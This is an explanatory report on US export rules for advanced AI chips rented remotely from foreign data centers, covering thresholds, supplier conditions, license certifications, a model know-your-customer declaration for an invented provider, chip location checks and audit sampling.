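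BIS's 50 percent test applies to one company at a time, since the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, refers to "an entity of concern". If five unrelated Chinese companies each rented 15 percent of a data center, Chinese customers would have 75 percent of it and the provider would fail Nvidia's condition, but none of the five would be the primary user. Conversely, a large provider that earned only a tenth of its revenue from Chinese companies but rented one small site entirely to one of them would meet Nvidia's condition and fail BIS's test.

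Meeting Nvidia's condition also doesn't ensure that a provider is below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A provider with 1,547 H100s could rent 49 percent of them, or 758, to a single Chinese company, which would be enough to require a license for its next shipment.

#### Sellers who want no Chinese customers at all

After BIS announced the November rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further and told neoclouds they could not buy the chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies, CNBC reported on 26 November. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* notes that CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and that neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately responded to CNBC. CNBC also reported that sellers appeared to be looking for new buyers for GPUs meant for data centers with Chinese customers.

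The rule is less strict, since it lets a data center serve companies from restricted countries up to the threshold, or beyond it with a license. But a seller has good commercial reasons to want a data center to have no Chinese customers at all. That is easier to check than how much computing power each customer can use, which may change after delivery. The seller risks penalties if it gets that amount wrong, and it loses little by refusing the sale if other buyers want the chips.

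The invented neocloud from earlier has 2,000 H100s. A Norwegian insurer uses 60 percent of them, a Dutch game studio with a parent in Shenzhen uses 35 percent, and a Singaporean contractor training a model for a Beijing company uses 5 percent. Its position depends on whose condition it has to meet:

| Condition | What it limits | Result for the neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reported condition | Non-Chinese companies must receive at least 51 percent of services | Met, with 65 percent by number of chips, or 60 percent if the contractor's work counts as Chinese |
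| Section 744.23, as BIS interprets it | One restricted-country company using more than half of the compute | Not exceeded, because the studio uses 35 percent |
| Section 744.24 | Restricted-country companies' access to more than 12,000,000 TPP | Exceeded if the studio and contractor count together |
| The sellers' reported warning | Any capacity rented to Chinese companies | Not met |

The neocloud would lose about a third of its business if it dropped the studio. A Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that even the 51 percent condition would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly.

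Promising to serve no Chinese companies also requires more checking than staying under the threshold of 758 H100s. A neocloud that verifies ownership documents only for customers with more than about 76 H100s, as suggested earlier, could miss a small Chinese customer. That would matter little for the threshold but would break the promise. Before signing, the neocloud should get the seller to define "Chinese company" in writing and limit the promise to what the neocloud knows after stated checks.

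### What license applications contain

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out in detail what it wants to know about remote users when a supplier applies for an export license. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS previously presumed that it would deny applications for these chips, but it now considers them case by case if the applicant provides a set of certifications.

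Several of them concern the "ultimate consignee", the company that will finally receive the chips. The applicant must:

- get a description of the consignee's KYC procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users, and send it to BIS
- list any intended IaaS customers located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters there
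- confirm that no military, military-intelligence or Entity List parties will get remote access to the chips
- describe the consignee's physical security

BIS wants to keep out the Chinese military and listed companies, and to see who else will use the chips. It isn't trying to keep out all Chinese customers, since the consignee in such a case is itself in China or Macau. A Shanghai cloud company would have to list nearly all its intended customers, because most would be Chinese.

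If the consignee or its customers provide IaaS, the applicant must also verify that they won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to end users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. They also may not give prohibited parties remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". These promises are hard for a cloud company to make about its customers. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which seems to break the promise if it is read literally. And a developer that runs a public chatbot can't easily tell whether a user works for the military.

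According to the preamble, the application must also commit the receiving facility to managing and limiting its customers' access, for inference as well as training. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate.

BIS seems to have underestimated the work. It expected the change to produce 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Listing a single cloud company's intended remote users and their ultimate parent companies could easily take days.

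#### Using the January rule as a guide

The January certifications do not apply to a Norwegian data center that needs a license under section 744.24 to serve the Chinese-owned studio. But BIS reviews those applications case by case too, and the certifications show in detail what it considers relevant. An applicant would do well to include the same description of KYC procedures, list of remote users and account of physical security.

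However, it should not copy the list of countries. Country Group D:5 includes Cambodia, for example, which is not among the eight places in the January rule. The January list also would not include the Singaporean contractor, because it covers only users located in one of the eight places or with a headquarters or parent there. Under the November rule, the contractor counts because of whom it works for.

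### Monthly reports on shipments

Suppliers can ship advanced chips to US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and the other four listed countries without the new country license, but only if someone files monthly reports. Under section 743.10, according to National Law Review (2026), each monthly report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
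- the export control classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP and quantity
- the date of the transaction

The report is due by the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that ships servers to an American company's site in Malaysia on Friday 29 January 2027 must report them by the next business day, Monday 1 February.

Law firms describe the duty to file slightly differently. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale place it on the exporter or supplier, while Katten says US-headquartered recipients must report. This difference doesn't matter when an American cloud company ships servers to its own foreign site, because the company is both exporter and recipient. In other cases, the supplier and the recipient should agree in the sales contract on who will file and when the recipient will provide its information.

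These reports help BIS compare where chips were supposed to go with where they are now. They are much less useful for finding out who rents the chips. The phrase "additional end users" might include cloud customers, but the other items all describe hardware and the companies that handle it. A cloud company could rent the same servers to a different customer every month, and a report on the original shipment would not reveal those changes.

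The separate filing for recommender systems can reveal more about a remote user than a monthly shipment report does.

### The pre-approval program that BIS has withdrawn

Data centers in specified countries could once apply for advance approval under the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in October 2024. Suppliers would then not need a separate license for each shipment to an approved data center. The program extended an older one that was for other kinds of buyers. Under section 748.15 of the EAR, participants in the older program must file reports and accept reviews by US officials, who may visit their sites.

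According to Mondaq, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data center program into "universal" and "national" status. It would have limited where in the world companies with universal status could place their computing power, and how many chips companies with national status could receive in each country. Both kinds of approval had conditions on access and security.

BIS removed the data center program in November 2026 but kept the older one. This was something of a loss for data centers with nothing to hide. Pre-approval would have required them to disclose a lot to a government, but it could have covered many shipments. A data center that buys from four suppliers may now have to give customer information to all four, each with its own questions and perhaps its own ban on Chinese customers.

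### Host governments

A data center's host government may want information too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Comparing the number of chips a site has imported with the power it draws could help detect diversion. If a site has imported 8,000 H100s but draws only enough power for 2,000, the other 6,000 are either idle or somewhere else. Neither figure identifies a remote user.

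A provider should keep its reports to different governments consistent, because the governments may compare them. When BIS reviews license applications for Malaysia and the other four listed countries, it considers how well each country cooperates with it on enforcement. This gives those countries a reason to share what they collect.

### How confidential the government keeps this information

Section 1761(h) of the US Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to withhold information it obtains in connection with license applications, reporting and recordkeeping requirements, and enforcement. This should cover the monthly reports, the recommender filings and lists of remote users. Competitors and journalists generally can't get this information through a Freedom of Information Act request.

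There are two main exceptions. The Secretary of Commerce may release the information after determining that doing so is in the national interest. Congress can also see it if the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests it. The committee may not publish material that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

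The government can still use information that it keeps confidential. Other agencies help BIS review license applications, and BIS can use what it learns to investigate the applicant or its customers. A provider considering a voluntary self-disclosure about past rentals should therefore not treat confidentiality as protection from a penalty.

The statute also doesn't protect the copy that a data center gives its supplier. If a salesperson at the supplier mentions the customer list to a rival neocloud, the data center has to rely on its confidentiality agreement. US law doesn't bind a foreign ministry that receives the same information, either. Owners' names and identity documents are personal data, so a data center with European customers has to consider data protection law before sending them to a supplier in another country. This is another reason to give a supplier only the results of checks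 when it doesn't need the documents.

### A model public declaration

A provider that decides to publish information about its customer checks has no official US form to follow. It could publish the questions it asks customers, as Edgevana does with its online questionnaire. But the questionnaire doesn't show how many buyers Edgevana has turned away or where its buyers come from. A KYC declaration would give the results of the checks as well as the procedure.

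The following model disclosure is an illustration, not an official form. The provider, Skarvik Compute, and all its figures are invented. Skarvik has 212 customers and rents out all of its 10,000 H100s. The last column lists the rule, proposal or paper that each item draws on.

| Item | Skarvik Compute's entry | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and sites | All customers at our two linked sites, which have 6,000 H100s in Norway and 4,000 in Finland, or 158,320,000 aggregate TPP. We have no other sites. | Section 744.24, which counts access across linked data centers |
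| Ownership threshold | We identify every owner of 10 percent or more. We also identify any owner or controller in Macau or a D:5 country, whatever the stake, except small shareholders of listed companies. | The 2024 proposal's test of ownership and control, with a lower percentage, and Note 3 of the November 2026 rule |
| Lists screened | We search the US Consolidated Screening List for customers, parents, owners and signatories. We also look for unlisted companies that sanctioned parties own by half or more. | US screening lists and the Treasury's 50% Rule |
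| Resellers | Six resellers rent 900 chips from us. All have agreed to make the same checks, and five have given us the results. The sixth, with 80 chips, must do so by 31 March 2027 or lose access. | The 2024 proposal's duties for foreign resellers |
| Share of compute by headquarters of the ultimate parent | Norway and the United States: 25–50 percent each. Germany and the United Kingdom: 10–25 percent each. China: 1–5 percent. All other countries together: 5–10 percent. Not established: under 1 percent. | The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule and Nvidia's reported condition; the bands are invented |
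| Highest access by or for restricted-country companies in 2026 | Between 50 and 75 percent of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, including work that other customers do for such companies and counting the sixth reseller's 80 chips in full. | Section 744.24 |
| Customers refused | We refused seven of 96 applicants in 2026. Four would not identify their owners, two would not name their clients, and one was on a US list. Five others withdrew when we asked about ownership. | Egan and Heim's proposed records of compute refused |
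| Auditor | A named firm with no financial stake in us examined 40 customer files and our chip allocation records for 2026. | BIS's 2025 advice on independent audits, and the independence test for chip-testing laboratories in its January 2026 rule |
| Date and signatory | Customer shares as of 31 December 2026. Signed on 20 January 2027 by our chief compliance officer, whose name and contact details follow. | BIS's 2025 advice on signed attestations |

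The figures behind the bands are as follows. Chinese companies rent 400 of Skarvik's H100s, and other customers use 40 more on behalf of Chinese companies. The sixth reseller's 80 chips might also serve restricted-country companies, which makes 520 in the worst case:

520 × 15,832 = 8,232,640 TPP, or 69 percent of the threshold

Skarvik needs a separate entry for access by or for restricted-country companies because the list of headquarters puts the 40 chips under the countries of the customers that rent them. A provider could truthfully report no Chinese customers in that list while renting its whole site to a Singaporean contractor that works only for Beijing companies.

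#### Choosing the bands

Bands keep a reader from working out exactly what one customer rents, but bands that are too wide reveal almost nothing. The November threshold is about 7.6 percent of Skarvik's compute, so a reader who sees "1–5 percent" for China can tell that Chinese companies' own rentals were below the threshold on 31 December. A band of 1–10 percent would not have shown whether they were above or below it.

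Percentages are less useful for a large provider. With 100,000 H100s, the threshold would be less than 0.8 percent of total compute, so a figure reported as "under 1 percent" could still be above it. This is another reason for Skarvik to report separately how close it came to the threshold.

A very small provider could reveal a single customer's usage even by publishing a percentage band. If the neocloud with three customers published that Chinese companies rented 25–50 percent of its compute, anyone who knew about the game studio could infer roughly how many chips the studio rented. The neocloud could use wider bands, or report only whether it had stayed under the threshold all year.

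The peak for the year matters because a provider can easily arrange its customer shares for a single day. It could let a large Chinese contract end on 30 December, publish its figures for the 31st and sign the customer again in January. By reporting the year's highest figure, Skarvik avoids giving the impression that it has done this.

Providers also need to report the number of applicants alongside the number of refusals, because seven refusals could come from a strict provider with 20 applicants or a lax one with 5,000. The reasons for refusal help too, because a provider that refuses only companies on US lists probably isn't looking hard at ownership. Skarvik counts withdrawals separately because an applicant that leaves when asked about its owners may have had something to hide or may have found a cheaper offer.

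#### How a vague version would read

Skarvik could instead have published this:

> Skarvik Compute is committed to complying with applicable export laws. We run risk-based know-your-customer checks, screen customers against relevant government lists and do not knowingly serve prohibited parties. We expect our partners to meet the same standards, and we regularly review our controls with independent experts.

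Every sentence in this statement could be true even if Skarvik had never asked a customer for its ultimate parent. "Relevant" lists could mean one list. A Chinese company that is on no list is not necessarily a "prohibited party", so Skarvik could rent it 1,000 H100s in Norway and still publish this statement. Skarvik can "expect" something of resellers without putting it in their contracts. The independent experts might have reviewed the written procedures without opening any customer files.

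The January 2026 rule also uses the phrase "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", but it requires the applicant to send BIS a description of those procedures. A provider can test its draft by asking what would make each sentence false. Skarvik's full declaration would be false if it had a third site, or if it had accepted one of the seven applicants. It is hard to think of anything that would clearly make the vague version false, except a customer that Skarvik knew to be prohibited.

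Even the full declaration leaves out customers' names, individual contracts and detailed usage records. It doesn't show whether a particular shipment needs a license, so Skarvik's supplier would still need its own answers. Whether a provider should publish a declaration at all and how anyone could check that it is true are separate questions.

### Which information goes to whom

In the table below, "expected" and "required" refer to US export rules, and "advisable" marks suggestions that go beyond what those rules expressly say. The last column shows what would appear in a voluntary declaration like Skarvik's.

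| Information | Chip supplier | US government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYC procedures | Expected | Required in applications under the January 2026 rule; otherwise the supplier should be able to provide them | Summary |
| Whether customers have owners or controllers in Macau or a D:5 country | Expected | The supplier should be able to provide it | Totals by headquarters only |
| Names of restricted-country customers | Advisable | Remote users in eight places required under the January 2026 rule; advisable in section 744.24 applications | No |
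| Names of other customers | Numbers may be enough | If BIS asks | No |
| Aggregate TPP available to restricted-country companies | Advisable, because the license requirement depends on it | Required in recommender filings; advisable in section 744.24 applications | Band |
| Largest restricted-country customer's share of each site | Advisable, because of BIS's 50 percent test | Advisable in license applications | No |
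| Work that customers do for restricted-country companies | Advisable | Advisable in license applications | Included in the band |
| Physical security | If the supplier asks | Required under the January 2026 rule | No |
| Hardware shipped to US-headquartered recipients in the five listed countries | The supplier usually has it already | Required monthly under section 743.10 | No |
| Possible past violations | After legal advice | BIS asks for voluntary self-disclosure | No |
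| Customers refused | Optional | If BIS asks | Number and reasons |
| Detailed usage and power records | No, totals are enough | If BIS asks | No |

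## How a provider's statements can be verified

Skarvik Compute, the invented provider behind the model declaration, states that it has 10,000 H100s at two sites, serves 212 customers and rents only a small share of its chips to Chinese companies. Nobody can test all of this with one check, since a visit to the server hall won't reveal who owns a customer in Singapore. An auditor has to break the declaration into separate claims and find a check for each that could show it to be false:

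| Claim | Check that could show it false | Who can do it | Main cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chips are at these sites | Counting serial numbers, or locating each chip by its signals | BIS, the supplier or an auditor; the chipmaker for signals | Travel and staff time, or software on every server | Who uses the chips |
| These are all the customers | Comparing usage, invoices and power with installed capacity | An auditor with access to the provider's records | Staff time | A customer acting for someone else |
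| These are the customers' owners | Company registers, and asking the customers directly | An auditor or supplier; anyone where registers are public | Search fees, translation and staff time | People holding shares for someone else |
| This is each customer's share | Daily records of which chips the provider allocated to whom | An auditor with access to the provider's records | Little, once the auditor has the records | Access that a customer passes on |
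| These customers work for restricted-country companies | Client contracts, usage patterns and reports from employees | An auditor, if the customer's contract allows it | Staff time, and some loss of the customer's privacy | Clients that nobody mentions |

Checks on hardware reveal very little about customers, because even a perfect count of a company's GPUs would not show who had rented them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described such a count at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes him as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the company's GPUs.

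### Counting the chips

A supplier can list the serial numbers of the servers it shipped, and an inspector can compare that list with the labels on the machines. Skarvik's 10,000 chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. If each label takes two minutes to find and read, two people could check them all in about 21 hours, so the count would cost a few days' wages plus travel. Because Skarvik has two linked sites, the inspectors should count both on the same day.

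A label identifies the server but doesn't prove which chips are inside. Software can list the chips' serial numbers, and the inspector can open some servers to confirm the list, although opening them may interrupt a customer's work. A small random sample is enough to detect a large loss. If a tenth of Skarvik's servers had no chips, opening 30 at random would give about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only five servers had no chips, the chance would be about 11 percent.

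The inspector should also give little or no notice, because an operator that knows the date of a visit months in advance can prepare for it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this point about a bill in Congress that refers to "periodic" audits, and compares the audits with nuclear inspections.

BIS conducts end-use checks, visiting foreign companies to confirm that a recipient exists and is using the goods as it said it would. These checks cover all controlled goods, so BIS has to divide its visits between data centers and recipients of other goods, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". If an officer needed two weeks to travel to a provider, count its chips, examine its customer files and write a report, that officer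 could cover about 25 providers a year, with no time for other work.

Suppliers can do some of these inspections. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would continue checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. A supplier already has the shipping records, and it can make access to the site a condition of sale. But it also wants to keep the customer, and finding missing chips could lead to an investigation of its own past sales.

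### Locating a chip by timing its signals

A chip's owner can also let someone check its location remotely. TechSpot describes the basic method, in which a server exchanges messages with the chip over a secure channel and measures how long they take. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

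maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that is supposed to be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. Through fiber, the chip can be at most 200 kilometers away, and even if the signal traveled at the full speed of light, the limit would be only 300 kilometers. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber.

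A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network. Signals rarely travel in a straight line, and equipment along the route adds delay. Timing replies to several servers in known places narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

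*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports the views of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Its members described early versions of chip location checks as "coarse but useful", with a resolution of a few hundred miles. That would distinguish Norway from China but might not settle whether a chip was in northern Vietnam or across the Chinese border. Near that border, a limit strict enough to catch every diverted chip would also flag some lawful ones. The members saw the signals mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate, such as those that stop responding or appear in an unexpected country.

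The checker also needs to know that the reply came from the right chip. Cryptography can help if the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored on it. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that a draft of the Chip Security Act, the main US bill on chip location, didn't specify how to verify a location if someone compromised the chip's secure area, or what would happen to users who falsified signals. An inspector should still visit some of the sites that report the right location.

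#### What Nvidia offers

To use Nvidia's product, Fleet Intelligence, the operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. NVIDIA (2026) presents it mainly as a data center management tool that tracks power, temperature, faults and inventory and checks that nobody has altered the chips' firmware (their built-in software). Nvidia has published the agent's code so customers can inspect what it does. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that Nvidia cannot use Fleet Intelligence to switch a chip off.

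The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it, and Jacobs concluded that this made it a weak defense against smuggling. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report, said that Southeast Asian providers now had to enroll if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software so that they could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted by Business Standard.

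TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that don't comply with the announced requirement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained how it will establish location during an audit. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, only about as many as ten providers of Skarvik's size would have. TecnoAndroid points out that this number doesn't show how well the software detects diversion.

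According to TecnoAndroid, the software runs on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but can cryptographically confirm that the hardware is genuine only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Skarvik's H100s are Hopper chips, so its auditor could use the software's inventory as a checklist but would have to rely more on reading labels and opening servers.

A provider also controls the servers on which the agent runs. That is fine when the provider is managing its own equipment, but an outside auditor needs independent evidence that the readings are real. Location data also doesn't identify tenants, so a neocloud could install the software on every server, pass every location check and still be wrong about who its customers are.

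#### The Chip Security Act

Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying where advanced chips are and to study further safeguards, and would require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion.

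The bill is not yet law, but its chances improved a great deal in December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The last approval came on 3 December. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese AI companies using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers.

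The Chip Security Act covers more than chip tracking, though supporters and critics often discuss it as a chip-tracking law. In the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. This could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations as an option. Commerce could therefore implement the law without any signals from chips. If it accepted attestations alone, the law might add little to the signed statements that BIS already recommends.

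Chip companies have disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

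Another supporter, Dorsey (2026), writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated timing-based location checks on H100s. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, criticizes trade associations for demanding proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect, since nobody is likely to deploy it at that scale without a law.

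Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that verifying a chip's location is infeasible, at least for finding out roughly which country it is in. A better objection is that the method hasn't been tested at scale. A demonstration on a few chips doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag lawful ones across thousands of sites with different networks. The Commerce Department could begin by using location signals only to choose sites for inspection, so that a false alarm would lead to a visit rather than the loss of a provider's license.

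The bill is about where chips are. The text quoted by Rehman requires reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". If Skarvik rented 1,000 H100s in Norway to a company in Beijing, the chips would still be in Norway, so a location check would show no diversion.

### Finding customers who are missing from the list

An auditor can read every file in a provider's customer records without noticing that one customer has no file. To look for missing customers, the auditor should start with the provider's chips and trace who used them. Each chip's hours were either rented to a customer, used by the provider, idle or out of service, and the hours in these four categories should add up to the total for all the chips.

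Suppose another provider with 10,000 H100s gives its auditor the figures for a 31-day month:

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 744 hours) | 7,440,000 |
| Invoiced to listed customers | 6,900,000 |
| Idle or under repair, according to maintenance records | 90,000 |
| Unexplained | 450,000 |

Dividing the unexplained hours by 744, the number of hours in a 31-day month, gives the equivalent of about 605 chips running all month. Their aggregate TPP is roughly 9.6 million, or 80 percent of the export threshold. The hours may have an innocent explanation, such as free trials or the provider's own research, but the provider should be able to show which. If it can't, it may have a customer that it didn't list.

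If the provider says the 605 chips were idle, power readings can help test that explanation, because idle servers should draw much less power than busy ones. At up to 10 kilowatts per server, the 605 chips would use at most about 0.76 megawatts at full load, or 6 percent of the whole fleet's 12.5 megawatts. Normal variation in a site's electricity bill could hide a difference that small, so the auditor should ask for readings from individual racks or servers.

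The auditor should also compare invoices with payments into the provider's bank account, preferably using statements directly from the bank. The auditor should ask for an explanation if a payment comes from a company that isn't on the customer list or if someone else always pays a customer's bills.

Monthly totals can't establish each customer's share for export purposes, because the threshold applies even to short rentals. A customer that rented 3,000 H100s for one weekend would average about 194 over a 31-day month. The auditor therefore needs daily allocation records for the whole year, which are also the best evidence for Skarvik's statement about its highest level of access in 2026.

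None of this requires the auditor to see a customer's code or data. But if a provider wrongly believes that a listed customer is acting for itself, the provider's books can still balance, because the hours, invoices and payments all belong to a real account.

### Checking owners and their clients

To check who owns a customer, the auditor should obtain company extracts directly from the official register and compare them with the copies in the provider's files. This guards against altered or outdated copies and shows whether an owner has changed since the provider's last check. Where registers don't name the ultimate owners, the auditor has only the papers the provider had, and may not be able to identify those owners any more reliably.

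An auditor can contact the provider's customers directly, as financial auditors do when they ask a company's debtors how much they owe. The auditor would write to ask how many chips the customer rents, who its parent company is and whether it works for companies from restricted countries. The auditor should find the customer's address independently of the provider. In its 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a telephone number that doesn't match the customer's supposed country as a warning sign. A customer can lie to the auditor as easily as to the provider, but its two answers may contradict each other, and the letter may reach someone who didn't know about the first answer.

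A customer's own clients are the hardest for an auditor to find. The auditor can ask to see the customer's contracts, if the provider reserved that right, and can compare the customer's stated plans with how it uses the compute. Neither check would reliably reveal a client that the customer had not disclosed.

Employees may know about such clients when no outside inspector does. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not retaliate. The bill still needed to pass the House. Because it concerns illegal exports, an employee who reported a misleading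 public KYC declaration might get nothing if no export violation had occurred.

### How many customer files to examine

Checking owners takes time, so an auditor will usually examine only some of the files. Suppose a provider has 200 customers and has misdeclared four of them, for example by listing a Chinese-owned company as Singaporean. The auditor draws 40 files at random. The chance that all four misdeclared customers are among the 160 files left unopened is:

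(160 × 159 × 158 × 157) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.41

The auditor therefore has about a 59 percent chance of drawing at least one of the four. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the auditor would have to examine 105 files, more than half of the total.

The 59 percent figure is optimistic because it holds only if the auditor recognizes the problem in every misdeclared file they examine. If they would notice it in only half of those files, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 34 percent. An auditor who finds one may still have missed some of the other three, so they should examine more files, starting with those of customers that have the same owners, address or salesperson.

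An audit of a sample can miss errors. If 13 of the 200 customers were misdeclared, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. Skarvik reports that an auditor examined 40 of its 212 files. A clean result from that sample would let a reader be fairly confident that errors aren't widespread, but not that there are none.

#### Always examining the largest customers

A random sample treats every customer alike, although some rent thousands of chips and others only one. Suppose the provider has 10,000 H100s. Its 20 largest customers rent 8,000 of them, and none of the other 180 rents more than 40. With the same 40 files to examine, the auditor could always take the 20 largest and draw the other 20 at random:

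| Where the four misdeclared customers are | 40 files at random | 20 largest, plus 20 at random |
|---|---|---|
| At least one among the 20 largest | 59% | 100% |
| All among the 180 smaller customers | 59% | 38% |

These figures again assume that the auditor recognizes a misdeclared customer when it opens the customer's file. The new method is worse at finding small misdeclared customers, but four of them together could rent at most 160 chips, or about 21 percent of the export threshold. A single large customer could exceed the threshold.

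Smaller customers could together exceed the limit only if at least 19 of them were misdeclared, since 18 customers with 40 chips each would have only 720 chips. If 19 of the 180 were misdeclared, the auditor's 20 random files would include at least one of them about 91 percent of the time. Examining the largest customers first is therefore much better for export controls, but it is less suitable for a provider that has promised a chip seller to have no Chinese customers at all.

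The auditor needs to combine related accounts before deciding which customers are largest. Tang and Tran warn that, to find links among many small accounts, providers might have to compare when customers log in, how they pay and how they organize their work, and that most of the people affected would be lawful users such as researchers and start-ups. An auditor can reduce this intrusion by starting with ownership and payment records and asking for behavioral data only when those records suggest a link.

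### Who should choose and pay the auditor

A provider that chooses its own auditor can replace one that asks awkward questions. Even an honest auditor that wants the same work next year could accept a weak explanation or decide that a missing document isn't serious enough to report.

BIS has given little guidance on audits of customer checks. Its 2025 advice suggests "independent third-party certified auditors" as an alternative to a supplier's own visit, without specifying who should certify them. These auditors would confirm only that the end user is authorized to operate at its location and that the data center has the infrastructure to run the servers. They could confirm both without checking who owns the data center's customers.

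The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule sets standards for the laboratories that test H200-class chips before export to China. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country, and must not have a financial interest in any party to the transaction. If it tests only a sample of a shipment, the laboratory chooses the sample. These rules would also work well for KYC audits, except perhaps the headquarters requirement, since an auditor in Norway may know more about Norwegian company records than an American one. It is particularly important that the auditor choose the sample, because a provider could pick its best files.

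A ban on financial interests doesn't remove the leverage, though, because an auditor can own no shares in a provider and still depend on its fees. Several arrangements would reduce this dependence, each with drawbacks:

| Who chooses | Who pays | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Provider | Easy to arrange | The provider can replace a strict auditor |
| Chip supplier | Provider, at a fee agreed in advance | The supplier faces penalties if the answers are wrong | The supplier also wants to make the sale |
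| Government | Government | The auditor doesn't depend on either company | Taxpayers bear the cost, and another country may not admit the auditor |
| Government, from an approved list | Providers, through a common fee | No provider pays its own auditor directly | Someone has to create and run the system |

Marc Seal, chief executive of the AI company Sortium, argues in DC Journal that the US government should "fund the referees" because strong enforcement costs less than losing the market to China. He doesn't give a figure. The case for public funding is reasonable because the national security benefits don't go mainly to the provider, but the government's export control agency is already short of resources.

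Until a government sets up something better, suppliers could agree on a short list of acceptable auditors and let the provider pay. The auditor would serve a fixed term of perhaps three years, choose which files to check, and send its findings to the suppliers and the provider at the same time. The provider couldn't dismiss the auditor after a bad report or keep the report to itself. A provider that buys from four suppliers could give them all the same audit, without giving each a list of its customers. The suppliers would need advice on antitrust law before agreeing on the list.

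### Chips in China and clouds outside it

An audit's value also depends on the auditor's access. The January 2026 rule lets some H200-class chips go to China if the recipient screens its remote users, and BIS says it will check the certifications. Tang and Tran doubt it can do this well. They argue that a recipient in China can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organizations makes the end use hard to judge. The United States also has little leverage over companies there.

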